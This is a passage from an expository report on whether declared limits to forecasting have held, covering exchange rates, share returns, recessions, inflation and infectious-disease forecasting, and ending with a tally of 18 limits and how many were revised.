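where b, slightly below one, is the weight on the future. Suppose that b is 0.98 a month and that, on average, half of any change in the fundamentals carries over into the next month's change. A quarter of the variation in the fundamentals is then predictable from month to month. For the exchange rate, the share is about 0.013%, because traders have already allowed for nearly everything they can foresee. Failure to beat "no change" is therefore weak evidence against such a model, although it's still bad news for anyone who needs a forecast.

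Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that exchange rate models now fit well. From 1999 to 2023, a model with monetary variables, the US trade balance and measures of global risk explained 25–40% of the monthly variation in the dollar's value against seven major currencies. In an Econbrowser guest post of the same title, they describe fitting the model to successive 20-year periods beginning in 1973. In the early periods the variables were usually insignificant and sometimes had the wrong sign, but the fit improved almost steadily. Engel and Wu credit better monetary policy. Once central banks committed to low inflation, exchange rates had less room to move simply because people expected them to.

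The result doesn't reverse Meese and Rogoff's, because the model explains each month's exchange rate partly from interest rates and risk in the same month, which a forecaster would also have to predict. Rogoff has said that the ultimate aim is a model that can forecast, not merely one that fits. Engel and Wu also produced some of the best evidence against a forecasting breakthrough. Several recent studies had found that the dollar was predictable one to five years ahead, but *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century* (Engel and Wu, 2023) found little evidence of this after correcting for small samples. Twenty years of data contain only four separate five-year periods, and two slow-moving series can easily seem related over so few.

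The limit has held for forecasts up to a year ahead. Economists have tried hundreds of times to beat a forecast of "no change", but models that succeeded for one currency and period have usually failed for others.

### Share prices

Economists had found something similar in share prices much earlier. In 1953 the statistician Maurice Kendall examined 22 weekly series of British share prices and American commodity prices, and found that past changes were almost no help in predicting the next. Paul Samuelson gave a reason in 1965. If traders already use everything they know, prices change only when traders learn something new, which they can't predict. Many economists came to treat share prices as a random walk, usually with an upward drift.

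In 1988 Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay rejected the random walk for weekly American share indexes from 1962 to 1985. In an index that weighted all companies equally, the correlation between one week's return and the next was about 0.3. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported the same year that the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) often explained more than a quarter of the variation in returns over two to four years. Both results came from fitting past data, whereas an investor at the time would have had to estimate the relationship from earlier data alone.

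Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal imposed that condition in 2008. They tested variables that other economists had proposed for predicting the American market, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation, on data that for some variables went back to the nineteenth century. The baseline was the average return up to the date of the forecast. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared baseline errors)

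which is negative when the forecast is worse than the average. Most of the variables scored below zero or did well only because of a few unusual years, such as the oil crisis of the 1970s. With Athanasse Zafirov, they repeated the exercise on data up to 2021 and added 29 variables from newer papers. More than a third of the new variables had lost their significance even in the fitted data, and half of the others forecast poorly. A small number still worked.

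In reply to the original study, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson argued that even a tiny positive score can be valuable. If the market's average monthly return above cash is a tenth of its standard deviation, a forecast that explains only 0.5% of the monthly variation could raise an investor's average return above cash by about half, though partly because the investor takes more risk. Campbell and Thompson also found that simple restrictions, such as never forecasting a return below that of cash, made many of the scores slightly positive.

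In conference slides titled *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Lazarus (2022) gives two possible explanations for the failures. Returns may be unpredictable, or they may depend on many variables in ways that change over time. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in the paper Lazarus was discussing, pursued the second possibility. They created up to 12,000 predictors from 15 standard ones by taking sines and cosines of random combinations, then fitted them all to only 12 months of returns. So many variables can fit 12 returns in infinitely many ways, so they used the fit with the smallest coefficients. They found that such models timed the American market better than simple ones did, and they proved that simple models can understate how predictable returns are. In an earlier working paper, they credited much of the gain to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

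Nagel (2025) gives a more mundane explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. With so little data, the forecast is just a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with the most weight on months when the predictors were closest to their current values. Because most of the predictors change slowly, those are usually the latest months. The method therefore buys when the market has recently risen, and it takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel tested this explanation on artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from the data would have reversed its strategy, but this one kept following recent rises and performed poorly.

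Nagel's test is strong evidence that the method wasn't discovering complex patterns, but it doesn't show that returns are unpredictable. A strategy of following recent rises worked on the real data, either because of a lasting feature of the market or by luck. Kelly and Malamud defended their findings later in 2025.

Few researchers still defend the strict random walk, in which past information is of no use. But they disagree about whether anyone can usefully forecast the return of the whole market.

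### Patterns that disappear once traders use them

A market forecast can be self-defeating even when it is right about the future price. Suppose a share costs £100, investors normally expect a return of 0.5% a month, and someone discovers that shares like this one reach £104 a month later. Traders who know this will buy until today's price is about £103.50. The price may still be £104 next month, but anyone who buys now earns only about the normal 0.5% instead of 4%. In the terms of the potato example, traders have pushed the price to a value consistent with the forecast.

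In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academics had used to predict which American shares would do best. They compared the returns from each during the period its discoverers had studied, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. The 26% drop is an upper estimate of the effect of chance patterns in the original data. Investors who had read the research probably caused most of the further drop.

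A pattern is more likely to last if exploiting it is expensive or risky. Shares in small companies, for example, can be so costly to trade that nobody profits from correcting their prices. The history of market forecasts is hard to interpret because a method that fails today may have worked when its discoverers tested it, and traders with a working method have good reason not to publish it.

### Recessions

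Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, wrote in 2001 that forecasters' record of failure to predict recessions was "virtually unblemished". He had compared private economists' average forecasts with what happened in 63 countries during the 1990s. The economists had predicted only two of 60 recessions a year in advance, and by April of the recession year they were still missing about two-thirds.

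In 2018 Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani extended the comparison to 1992–2014, which included the global financial crisis. Of 153 recession years, private forecasters had predicted five by April of the year before. Forecasts by official bodies were almost identical. Both groups usually realised that a recession year would be worse than normal, but underestimated how much worse until the year was nearly over.

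Some of this failure comes from the way economists report forecasts. Suppose an economist correctly sees a 20% chance that the economy will shrink by 2% and an 80% chance that it will grow by 3%. The average is 2% growth, so the published forecast shows no recession, even though the risk is twice the usual one in ten. In this example, the forecast would turn negative only if the chance of recession rose above 60%. Governments may also cut taxes or interest rates when they see a recession coming, and if they prevent it, the forecast that predicted it is counted as wrong. Neither explanation covers forecasts that were still far too high after the recession had begun.

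Probability forecasts have done better, at least in the United States. Long-term interest rates are usually higher than short-term ones, but short-term rates have risen above long-term rates before every American recession since the late 1960s. Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams showed in 2009 that a simple model using only the gap between the two rates had predicted recessions several quarters ahead better than professional forecasters.

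The signal then gave a prominent false alarm. Short-term rates rose above long-term ones in late 2022 and stayed there for about two years. The New York Federal Reserve's version of the model put the chance that the country would be in recession in May 2024 at roughly 70%. Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal in October 2022 had put the chance of a recession within a year at 63%. No recession came in either period. A 70% forecast should be wrong three times in ten, but with fewer than ten recessions in the record, it's hard to tell whether the miss was chance or the model had stopped working.

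The verdict is "replaced", on fairly thin evidence. Nobody can reliably predict a year ahead whether there will be a recession, but some forecasters' estimates of the chance of one have been more accurate than the long-run average.

### Inflation

Predictability can also fall. Earlier studies had found unemployment useful for predicting American inflation. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that for 1984 to 1999, standard models based on unemployment did no better than assuming prices would rise as much over the next year as they had over the last.

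James Stock and Mark Watson pointed out in 2007 that errors in inflation forecasts had shrunk since the mid-1980s because inflation itself had become steadier, but that elaborate models had lost most of their advantage over simple ones. Suppose inflation once varied around its average by three percentage points and forecasts missed by 1.5. The forecasts then removed 75% of the squared error that would come from always predicting the average. If inflation now varies by only one point and forecasts miss by 0.8, they remove just 36%, even though their errors are much smaller.

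Stock and Watson described inflation as a slowly moving trend plus temporary noise. During the 1970s the trend moved a lot, so a forecaster could improve predictions by tracking what was driving it. After 1984 the trend barely moved, and most of the remaining variation in inflation was noise.

Successful policy could produce this pattern. If a central bank raises interest rates by the right amount whenever low unemployment threatens to push up inflation, low unemployment will no longer be followed by higher inflation, just as a good thermostat keeps the temperature indoors from following the weather outside. Engel and Wu credit the same kind of policy with making exchange-rate models fit better, so a single change may have made one economic relationship clearer while hiding another.

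The hidden relationships can reappear when policy fails or the economy suffers a large shock. In a later study, Stock and Watson found that unemployment did help to forecast inflation when unemployment was far from its normal level. Forecasters also did badly when inflation surged after the pandemic. In December 2021, Federal Reserve officials typically forecast 2.6% inflation for 2022, but the actual figure was more than twice that.

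Inflation forecasts have nevertheless improved slightly on Atkeson and Ohanian's limit. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared many methods in 2013, using only the data available at the time of each forecast, and found that the Federal Reserve's staff and surveys of economists produced the best forecasts. These beat the simple baseline, but most of their advantage came from estimating current inflation and the level where it would eventually settle. A rule that moved smoothly from the first estimate to the second did almost as well.

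## Have epidemics become easier to forecast?

Forecasters can now predict deaths and hospital admissions from some infectious diseases a few weeks ahead more accurately than simple baselines do. They still can't reliably say when a growing epidemic will peak, or when and where the next pandemic will begin. Measles has turned out to be more predictable than some researchers thought around 1990.

### Measles

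Before vaccination, measles struck some cities every two years and others at irregular intervals. In 1990 George Sugihara and Robert May argued in Nature that the irregularity in New York was chaos. They forecast the city's monthly cases by finding similar stretches earlier in the record, and the forecasts got worse as the lead time grew. Chaos should produce that pattern, whereas a regular cycle with random errors should be about as easy to forecast many months ahead as one. Chickenpox behaved like a regular cycle. Lars Olsen and William Schaffer reached a similar conclusion about measles in Science the same year. If measles was chaotic, nobody could forecast a city's outbreaks very far ahead.

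Sugihara and May used only the case counts. Later models also tracked the number of people who could still catch the disease. In a simplified form, each step covers two weeks, roughly the time between one case and the next that it causes:

I(t + 1) = β(t) × S(t) × I(t)

S(t + 1) = S(t) + B(t) − I(t + 1)

Here I is the number of new cases, S the number of susceptible people, B the number of births, and β the rate of transmission, which rises during school terms. An outbreak uses up susceptible children, and births replace them. Suppose cases can grow only when a city has more than 100,000 susceptible people, and an outbreak has just reduced the number to 70,000. Cases cannot grow again for about 30 weeks if there are 2,000 births a fortnight, or about 20 weeks if there are 3,000.

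Nobody counts susceptible children directly, but almost every child used to catch measles, so modellers could estimate the number by comparing births with reported cases. In 2000 David Earn and colleagues showed that a model of this kind could explain why the time between outbreaks changed. London had roughly yearly outbreaks during the baby boom after the Second World War, then one every two years once births had fallen. Vaccination has much the same effect as a fall in births, because it also reduces the supply of susceptible children.

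Most of this evidence comes from hindcasts that used the actual birth figures, but at least one prospective forecast has succeeded. In 1996 Mick Roberts and Martin Tobias built a model for New Zealand that predicted an epidemic in 1997. The epidemic began some months earlier than they expected, and a vaccination campaign prompted partly by the forecast cut it short. Britain had acted on a similar warning in 1994 by vaccinating more than seven million schoolchildren. The predicted epidemic never came, so nobody can tell how accurate the warning was.

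The verdict for measles is "moved" in places with good records of births and vaccinations. However, measles epidemics still appear to have been chaotic in some places. In 2008, Matthew Ferrari and colleagues found signs of chaos in Niger, where birth rates are high and transmission is very seasonal. In 2016, Benjamin Dalziel and colleagues argued that measles had also been chaotic in many American cities, because the seasonal pattern of contact between children differed slightly from Britain's.

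### Seasonal influenza

Nobody seems to have published a formal limit on forecasting seasonal flu. The best-known claim about flu forecasting was too optimistic. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from people's searches. Its researchers tested 50 million search terms and kept the 45 that best matched official figures on visits to doctors. Those figures took a week or two to appear, so Google could publish its estimates first.

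Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate of the peak was about double the official figure. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Projecting forward from official figures that were three weeks old would have been more accurate. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only a few years of weekly flu data, so some were bound to match by chance, or because they also rose in winter, as searches about high-school basketball did. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

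The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began a more careful test in 2013. In its yearly challenge, now called FluSight, teams submit forecasts before the outcomes are known. In the first round, only one of 13 forecasts made in early December 2013 predicted the timing of the national peak to within a week. Nicholas Reich and colleagues later compared 22 models over seven seasons, mostly using retrospective forecasts. More than half beat the historical average at forecasting flu-like illness one to three weeks ahead, and at forecasting the timing and size of the peak.

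Since 2021 the main target has been the number of people admitted to hospital with confirmed flu each week. Teams give a range of probabilities, and the CDC combines them by taking the median. The baseline predicts that next week's number will be the same as last week's, with a margin based on past weekly changes. The score for an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is

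(α/2) × (u − l) + the distance by which the outcome missed the interval

and a full score averages this over many intervals, with lower scores being better. For example, if a 95% interval runs from 100 to 300 and the outcome is 350, the score is 5 + 50 = 55. A wider interval from 50 to 400 would have scored 8.75. Forecasters therefore lose a little for being vague and a lot for being wrongly confident.

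In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that, by this measure, the combined forecast had 18% less error than the baseline in 2021–22 and 23% less in 2022–23. Most individual models did worse than the combined forecast, but one from Carnegie Mellon University did better in both seasons. Including the combined forecast, only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. In 2022–23, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In the worst week, when admissions were climbing steeply, the one-week-ahead intervals contained only 29%.

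*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2024–25. Its figures imply that the combined forecast for states and territories had 27%, 25% and 40% less error than the baseline in three successive seasons. Flu had several peaks in the last of these, and the combined forecast's score worsened from 43 to 75, while the baseline's worsened more, from 57 to 125. The larger gap that season therefore doesn't mean that forecasts got better.

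FluSight forecasts have therefore shown modest skill up to about a month ahead. That is long enough to help a hospital arrange staff, but the forecasts are least reliable when admissions are changing fastest.

### An entropy barrier

A more general limit appeared in 2019. Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, measured how orderly the records of nine diseases were, using more than 25 years of weekly data from American states. Their measure, permutation entropy, ignores the size of an outbreak and looks only at the order of successive values. Any three different weekly counts can come in six orders, such as "low, middle, high". If H is the entropy calculated from how often each order occurs, predictability is

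χ = 1 − H / ln 6

Predictability ranges from zero for a completely random series to one for a series that only rises. If 40% of the triplets rise steadily, 40% fall steadily and the other four orders make up 5% each, predictability is about 0.26. Scarpino and Petri also used longer sequences, choosing the length that gave the lowest entropy.

Scarpino and Petri found that most single outbreaks were fairly predictable, but that predictability fell for every disease as the record got longer, whereas a longer record normally helps a forecaster, even in a chaotic system. They attribute the fall to changes in how diseases spread as people alter their behaviour, health services vaccinate and pathogens evolve. The record of measles in Texas supports this. It alternated between periods almost as orderly as a regular wave and periods close to random noise, and it became less predictable soon after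 the vaccine arrived. They concluded that accurate forecasts beyond a single outbreak "may be impossible to achieve".

That conclusion goes further than the measure can support. Permutation entropy reflects only the order in the case counts, and a forecaster may have other information. Including births in models, for example, helped explain the irregular timing of measles outbreaks. Missing data can also make a disease look less predictable than it is. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* tested this on eight of the same diseases by randomly discarding some reported cases, and the entropy rose.

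For most of these diseases, nobody has yet shown that they can forecast detailed case counts beyond the current outbreak, but few people have seriously tested whether it is possible.

### The turning point of a growing epidemic

In the spring of 2020 many governments wanted to know when COVID-19 cases would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, argued that nobody could say precisely. They used a model in which a share q of susceptible people enters lockdown each day and a share p of those in lockdown leaves it. If each infected person would infect β others a day without a lockdown, and infected people recover or die at a rate r, the number of active cases grows at a daily rate of

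g(t) = β × (p + q e^(−(p + q)t)) / (p + q) − r

The fraction is the share of people still outside lockdown after t days.

A small difference in p, the share of people in lockdown who leave it each day, can determine whether cases eventually fall or keep growing. Suppose two large countries each begin a lockdown with 1,000 active cases and the values that Castro and colleagues got from Spanish data (β = 0.425, r = 0.021 and q = 0.062), but p is 0.2% in the first and 0.4% in the second. After 18 days, the first has about 70,900 active cases and the second about 73,000, a 3% difference that reporting errors would easily hide. In the first country, cases peak on day 62 at about 341,000. In the second, they have passed 500,000 by then and reach about 750,000 by day 120. They keep growing by about 0.5% a day until the country begins to run out of people to infect or something else changes.

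Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and estimated a 26% chance that the existing measures would make cases peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether 26% was right. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the model's estimate of when the epidemic would end spanned about three months.

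They also claimed that the problem would remain with perfect data, because fitting the model to error-free artificial data still gave a wide range of futures. This part of their case is weaker, because in their model an exact record of the early curve is enough to calculate the later one. At least some of the spread must have come from their fitting method, which allowed for random errors of unknown size. Their result is better understood as a limit for forecasters who have realistic data and must also guess how people will behave.

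Other outbreaks also suggest that turning points are hard to forecast in practice. For SARS in Toronto in 2003, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect turning points only five to ten days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the total number of cases stabilized only after the turning point. Some forecasts have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes one, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the city's turning point on 13 April. But the lead time was only three days, and so many people were making forecasts during the pandemic that some were likely to be right by luck.

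The verdict is "stood", because no method has repeatedly predicted the turning points of new epidemics with useful precision. This doesn't conflict with the flu results, because flu peaks nearly every winter, which gives forecasters many past peaks to learn from.

Small outbreaks are hard to forecast for a different reason. Drake (2005), in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*, argued that precise forecasts of an outbreak's size may be impossible however good the information is. If each case infects 0.8 others on average, the outbreak must eventually die out. In the standard model of random transmission, such an outbreak, starting with one person, averages five cases with a standard deviation of about 13. More than half of these outbreaks end with the first case, while a few become much larger. According to *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks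 of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, the standard deviation is larger than the average unless people stop being infectious at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. Better estimates of the average rates can't remove this limit, because it follows from the model's assumptions, but knowing who had actually met whom could.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

Early forecasts of COVID-19 were often badly wrong, in both directions. In March 2020, New York state officials, relying on models, expected to need as many as 140,000 hospital beds, but the number of patients in hospital peaked at under 19,000. In early April, a prominent University of Washington model predicted about 60,000 American deaths by August, but there were more than 150,000.

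That June, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) published an opinion paper called *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things. Despite the title, they thought forecasters could fix some of the problems, partly by modelling a range of outcomes. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that Ioannidis considered such forecasts necessary but unreliable, while the writer Nassim Taleb thought it was a mistake to base decisions on any single number when the process can produce extreme outcomes.

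By then the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts had begun a large prospective test, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week from April 2020 and combined them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. The combined forecast had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the previous week's deaths, and it was the only one to beat that baseline in every state and territory. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Nine of the 27 models other than the baseline did no better than the baseline.

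Accuracy fell quickly with lead time. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. But the baseline's error also nearly doubled between one week and four, so more models beat it at four weeks than at one. The largest errors at long lead times came from underestimating the chance that deaths would rise. Forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

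Deaths are also easier to forecast than cases. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for weeks, so recent cases give forecasters an early indication of deaths. They have no equally good indicator for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level. The combined forecast beat it on average, but when cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* scored the forecasts by percentage error and found that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change.

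Much of the difficulty came from how people responded. Infections depend on how many people each person meets, which depends on government rules and on how frightened people are, and a forecast can change both. The Hub asked teams to allow for every way policy and behaviour might change, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models assumed one particular course. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that such changes made forecasts less accurate.

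Some forecasters have responded by projecting what would happen under stated conditions. From late 2020 the Scenario Modeling Hub, an American group, published projections for several months ahead, each assuming a particular level of vaccination or social restriction. Emily Howerton and colleagues found in 2023 that the assumptions stayed reasonably close to reality for about 22 weeks on average, before events such as the arrival of a new variant made them obsolete.

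The claim that forecasting had failed was fair about early 2020 but too broad in general. The best verdict is "replaced". The early models tried to predict the course of the pandemic months ahead, and nobody learned to do that, but combined forecasts gave useful probabilities for deaths up to about a month ahead.

### The next pandemic and the next flu strain

In the 2010s some virologists proposed cataloguing most of the unknown viruses in wild animals, partly to find the ones most likely to cause a pandemic. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued in *Pandemics* that this would advance biology but do little to help prevent outbreaks. They wrote that "no amount of DNA sequencing can tell us when or where" the next outbreak will appear (quoted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*). They wanted to spend the money on quickly detecting new infections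 in people.

Caitlin Rivers and Samuel Scarpino replied in Nature that modelling the course of an outbreak works. That is compatible with the original argument, which was about where outbreaks come from. Earlier that year, Shaman (2018) had argued in *Pandemic preparedness and forecast* for systems that would both increase surveillance and forecast how outbreaks grow and spread. Surveillance and forecasting support each other, because a forecast of an outbreak's growth depends on the quality of the reports of its first cases.

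COVID-19 began about 18 months after Holmes and colleagues published their article. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus might cause a pandemic, but nobody had forecast when or where. The 2009 flu pandemic was also a surprise. Many experts were watching bird flu in Asia when a virus from pigs began to spread in Mexico. Researchers can estimate how often pandemics happen, much as seismologists do for earthquakes. In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used four centuries of records to calculate that a person has roughly a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 in their lifetime. But so few pandemics have occurred that nobody can check such a figure properly. This report rates the claim that the next pandemic can't be predicted as "stood".

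Predicting which strain of seasonal flu will dominate is easier, because the candidates are already circulating and laboratories around the world sample them constantly. The World Health Organization (WHO) has to choose strains for the northern hemisphere's vaccine each February, more than six months before flu season. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig tested a model of competition between strains on past flu seasons and showed that it could often predict which groups of strains would grow over the following year.

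Machine learning has since improved on the WHO's choices of flu vaccine strains in tests on past seasons. In 2025 Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues described VaxSeer, a system that estimates how common each strain will become and how well each candidate vaccine would match it. They compared its choices with the WHO's over ten past seasons. For H3N2, a type of flu that changes especially fast, VaxSeer's choice matched the circulating viruses better in nine seasons. For H1N1 it did as well or better in six. However, VaxSeer's designers could check its performance on past seasons while developing it, whereas the WHO had to choose without knowing the outcome. A fair comparison would require the designers to publish VaxSeer's choices each February before the WHO announces its own.

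Some strains spread too late for any method to pick them in February. A new branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread around the world in the second half of 2025, months after the WHO had chosen the vaccine's strains, and the vaccine was a poor match for it. John Huddleston and colleagues found that choosing strains six months ahead instead of twelve would improve forecasts more than sharing virus samples faster would. Faster vaccine manufacturing could therefore reduce the uncertainty even if nobody learned to predict flu's evolution further ahead.

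## How often were declared limits revised, and which kinds stood?

Of 18 limits declared in weather, climate, seismology, economics and epidemiology, seven have been revised and four have stood. In another four cases, forecasters switched to a different target, and experts disagree about the remaining three. The share revised is 39%, or 61% if replaced targets count. These figures come from a new count of a hand-picked sample, and there seems to be no systematic survey of declared limits that could confirm them.

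### The count

The table lists declared limits that others have since seriously tried to beat. Under "ground", "argument" includes loose arguments from principle as well as proofs, and "calculation" includes results computed from past records as well as from models. The last column gives the number of years between the declaration and the main result supporting the verdict.

| Declared limit | Year | Ground | Verdict | Years until revision |
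|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic forecasting in general | 1928 | Argument | Moved | No clear date |
| Share prices | 1953 | Failures | Contested | – |
| The growth of knowledge | 1957 | Argument | Replaced | 58 |
| Daily weather beyond two weeks, in practice | 1966 | Calculation | Replaced | 49 |
| Daily weather beyond a few weeks, in principle | 1969 | Calculation | Contested | – |
| Exchange rates up to a year ahead | 1983 | Failures | Stood | – |
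| Measles outbreaks | 1990 | Calculation | Moved | 10 |
| El Niño, from before spring | 1992 | Failures | Moved | 27 |
| Weather from past records alone | 1994 | Calculation | Moved | 29 |
| Individual earthquakes | 1997 | Failures | Stood | – |
| The North Atlantic Oscillation | 1999 | Failures | Moved | 15 |
| Recessions a year ahead | 2001 | Failures | Replaced | 8 |
| Inflation, better than "no change" | 2001 | Failures | Moved | 12 |
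| An upper bound on climate sensitivity | 2007 | Calculation | Contested | – |
| More accurate hurricane tracks | 2018 | Plateau | Moved | 6 |
| When and where the next pandemic starts | 2018 | Argument | Stood | – |
| The turning point of a new epidemic | 2020 | Calculation | Stood | – |
| The course of COVID-19 | 2020 | Failures | Replaced | 2 |

The count leaves out two limits for epidemics, the 2019 entropy barrier and the 2005 limit on predicting the size of small outbreaks, because few people have tried to beat them. Counting both as "stood" would lower the two shares to 35% and 55%. The count also leaves out earthquake rates because nobody had declared them unpredictable.

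Under a strict rule, only "moved" counts as a reduction in uncertainty. Under a lenient rule, "replaced" counts too. For a share p of n limits, Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The results depend on how the three contested limits are treated:

| Contested limits | Strict share | Lenient share |
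|---|---|---|
| Counted as not reduced | 39% (20–61%) | 61% (39–80%) |
| Left out | 47% (25–70%) | 73% (48–89%) |
| Counted as reduced | 56% (34–75%) | 78% (55–91%) |

The standard of evidence matters as much. The evidence for El Niño, the North Atlantic Oscillation and measles comes mostly from hindcasts. Not counting those three as moved would lower the strict share in the first row from 39% to 22%.

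Wilson's method also assumes that the 18 limits are independent draws from a larger population. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. For example, two of the limits concern nearly the same weather horizon, and several others moved partly because of the same advances in computers and satellites.

### Which limits people remember

People tend to retell the stories of limits that were later overturned. The website Famous Scientists lists refuted claims by eminent researchers, along with Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The list can't support the law, because it leaves out everyone who was right. Correct scepticism is less memorable. The online discussion *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* gives the example of physicists' doubts about hydrinos, a supposed low-energy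 form of hydrogen. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* describes total reversals in scientific thinking as rare. Many correct limits, such as the unpredictability of next week's lottery numbers, never appear in print because they are too obvious to write a paper about.

This bias could be large. If limits that moved were three times as likely to get into the table as limits that did not, the observed odds of 7 to 11 would correspond to true odds of 7 to 33. The strict share would then be 18% instead of 39%, and the lenient share 34% instead of 61%. The factor of three is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one.

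Other omissions make the table understate how often declared limits were passed. Landsea and Cangialosi mention several studies from the late 1980s to the early 2000s that calculated limits on the accuracy of hurricane track forecasts. Forecasters had passed most of those limits by 2018, but the table includes only the 2018 claim.

Vague claims about limits can't be counted as revised or upheld, because nobody can test them. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, reviewed attempts to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Researchers had used such different data, targets and scores that nobody could tell whether forecasts were improving or approaching a limit. One group claimed "high accuracy" at predicting viral posts, but its method only had to say whether a post would pass a certain number of shares, and a naive rule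 also did very well at that. With unusually rich data, Martin and colleagues' own best model explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. They argued that the real limit was probably not much higher, which is at least precise enough to test. They based this on simulations in which even small errors in judging a post's quality greatly reduced accuracy.

Recently declared limits have had little time to fail. The six dated limits that moved did so after 6 to 29 years, with a median of 13.5. Of the four that stood, only those for earthquakes and exchange rates are older than that median. Excluding the four limits declared since 2010 changes the shares only slightly, to 43% and 64%, because two of those four had already moved or been replaced.

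### Predictability announced and then withdrawn

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In the same fields, at least eight claims of predictability later failed:

- the predicted date of the Parkfield earthquake
- Japan's three-day warnings for Tōkai
- Brian Brady's prediction of an enormous earthquake off Peru
- the 1995 claim to have removed El Niño's spring barrier
- Google Flu Trends
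- long-range forecasts of the dollar
- inflation forecasts based on unemployment
- most of the variables that economists had proposed for predicting American share returns

Only seven declared limits were revised, so the two mistakes look about equally common. The comparison is rough because nobody has a full list of either.

Economic forecasting as a whole went through a similar reversal. According to Makridakis and Bakas's *Forecasting and Uncertainty*, the field expanded in the 1960s and 1970s on the hope that computers would make social science as predictive as physics. The energy crisis of 1973–74, the stagnation and inflation that followed, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 each damaged that hope, while weather forecasts kept improving.

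### Did the ground for a limit matter?

The grounds for declaring a limit were a poor guide to whether it was later revised. One of the three limits based on argument was revised, as were two of the six based on calculation and three of the eight based on failures. The only limit based mainly on a plateau was also revised, but one case is too few to show a pattern.

It can also be hard to tell what a declared limit was based on. The hurricane researcher Kerry Emanuel, quoted in Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, said Lorenz had proved that weather is unpredictable beyond some horizon, even in principle, but *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* calls the two-week figure a hypothesis.

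Whether a limit stood seems to have depended more on what was being forecast than on the grounds for declaring the limit. Three of the four limits that stood concern large earthquakes, pandemics and the turning points of new epidemics. These outcomes can depend on details that nobody can measure beforehand, and forecasters have few similar cases to learn from. The fourth concerns exchange rates, where traders remove most of the predictability by acting on it. Most of the limits that were revised concern things that recur often or depend on conditions that change slowly, such as sea temperatures or the number of children who can still catch measles.

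This pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from 11 cases whose outcomes were already known. It may also partly reflect how easy it is to demonstrate skill. A forecaster can show skill with hurricanes in a few seasons, but one who could predict pandemics might need centuries to prove it.

### How the limits moved

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide the error in a forecast into parts that researchers can reduce in different ways. In simplified form,

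actual outcome = current forecast + gain from a better model + gain from measuring past outcomes better + gain from better inputs + chance

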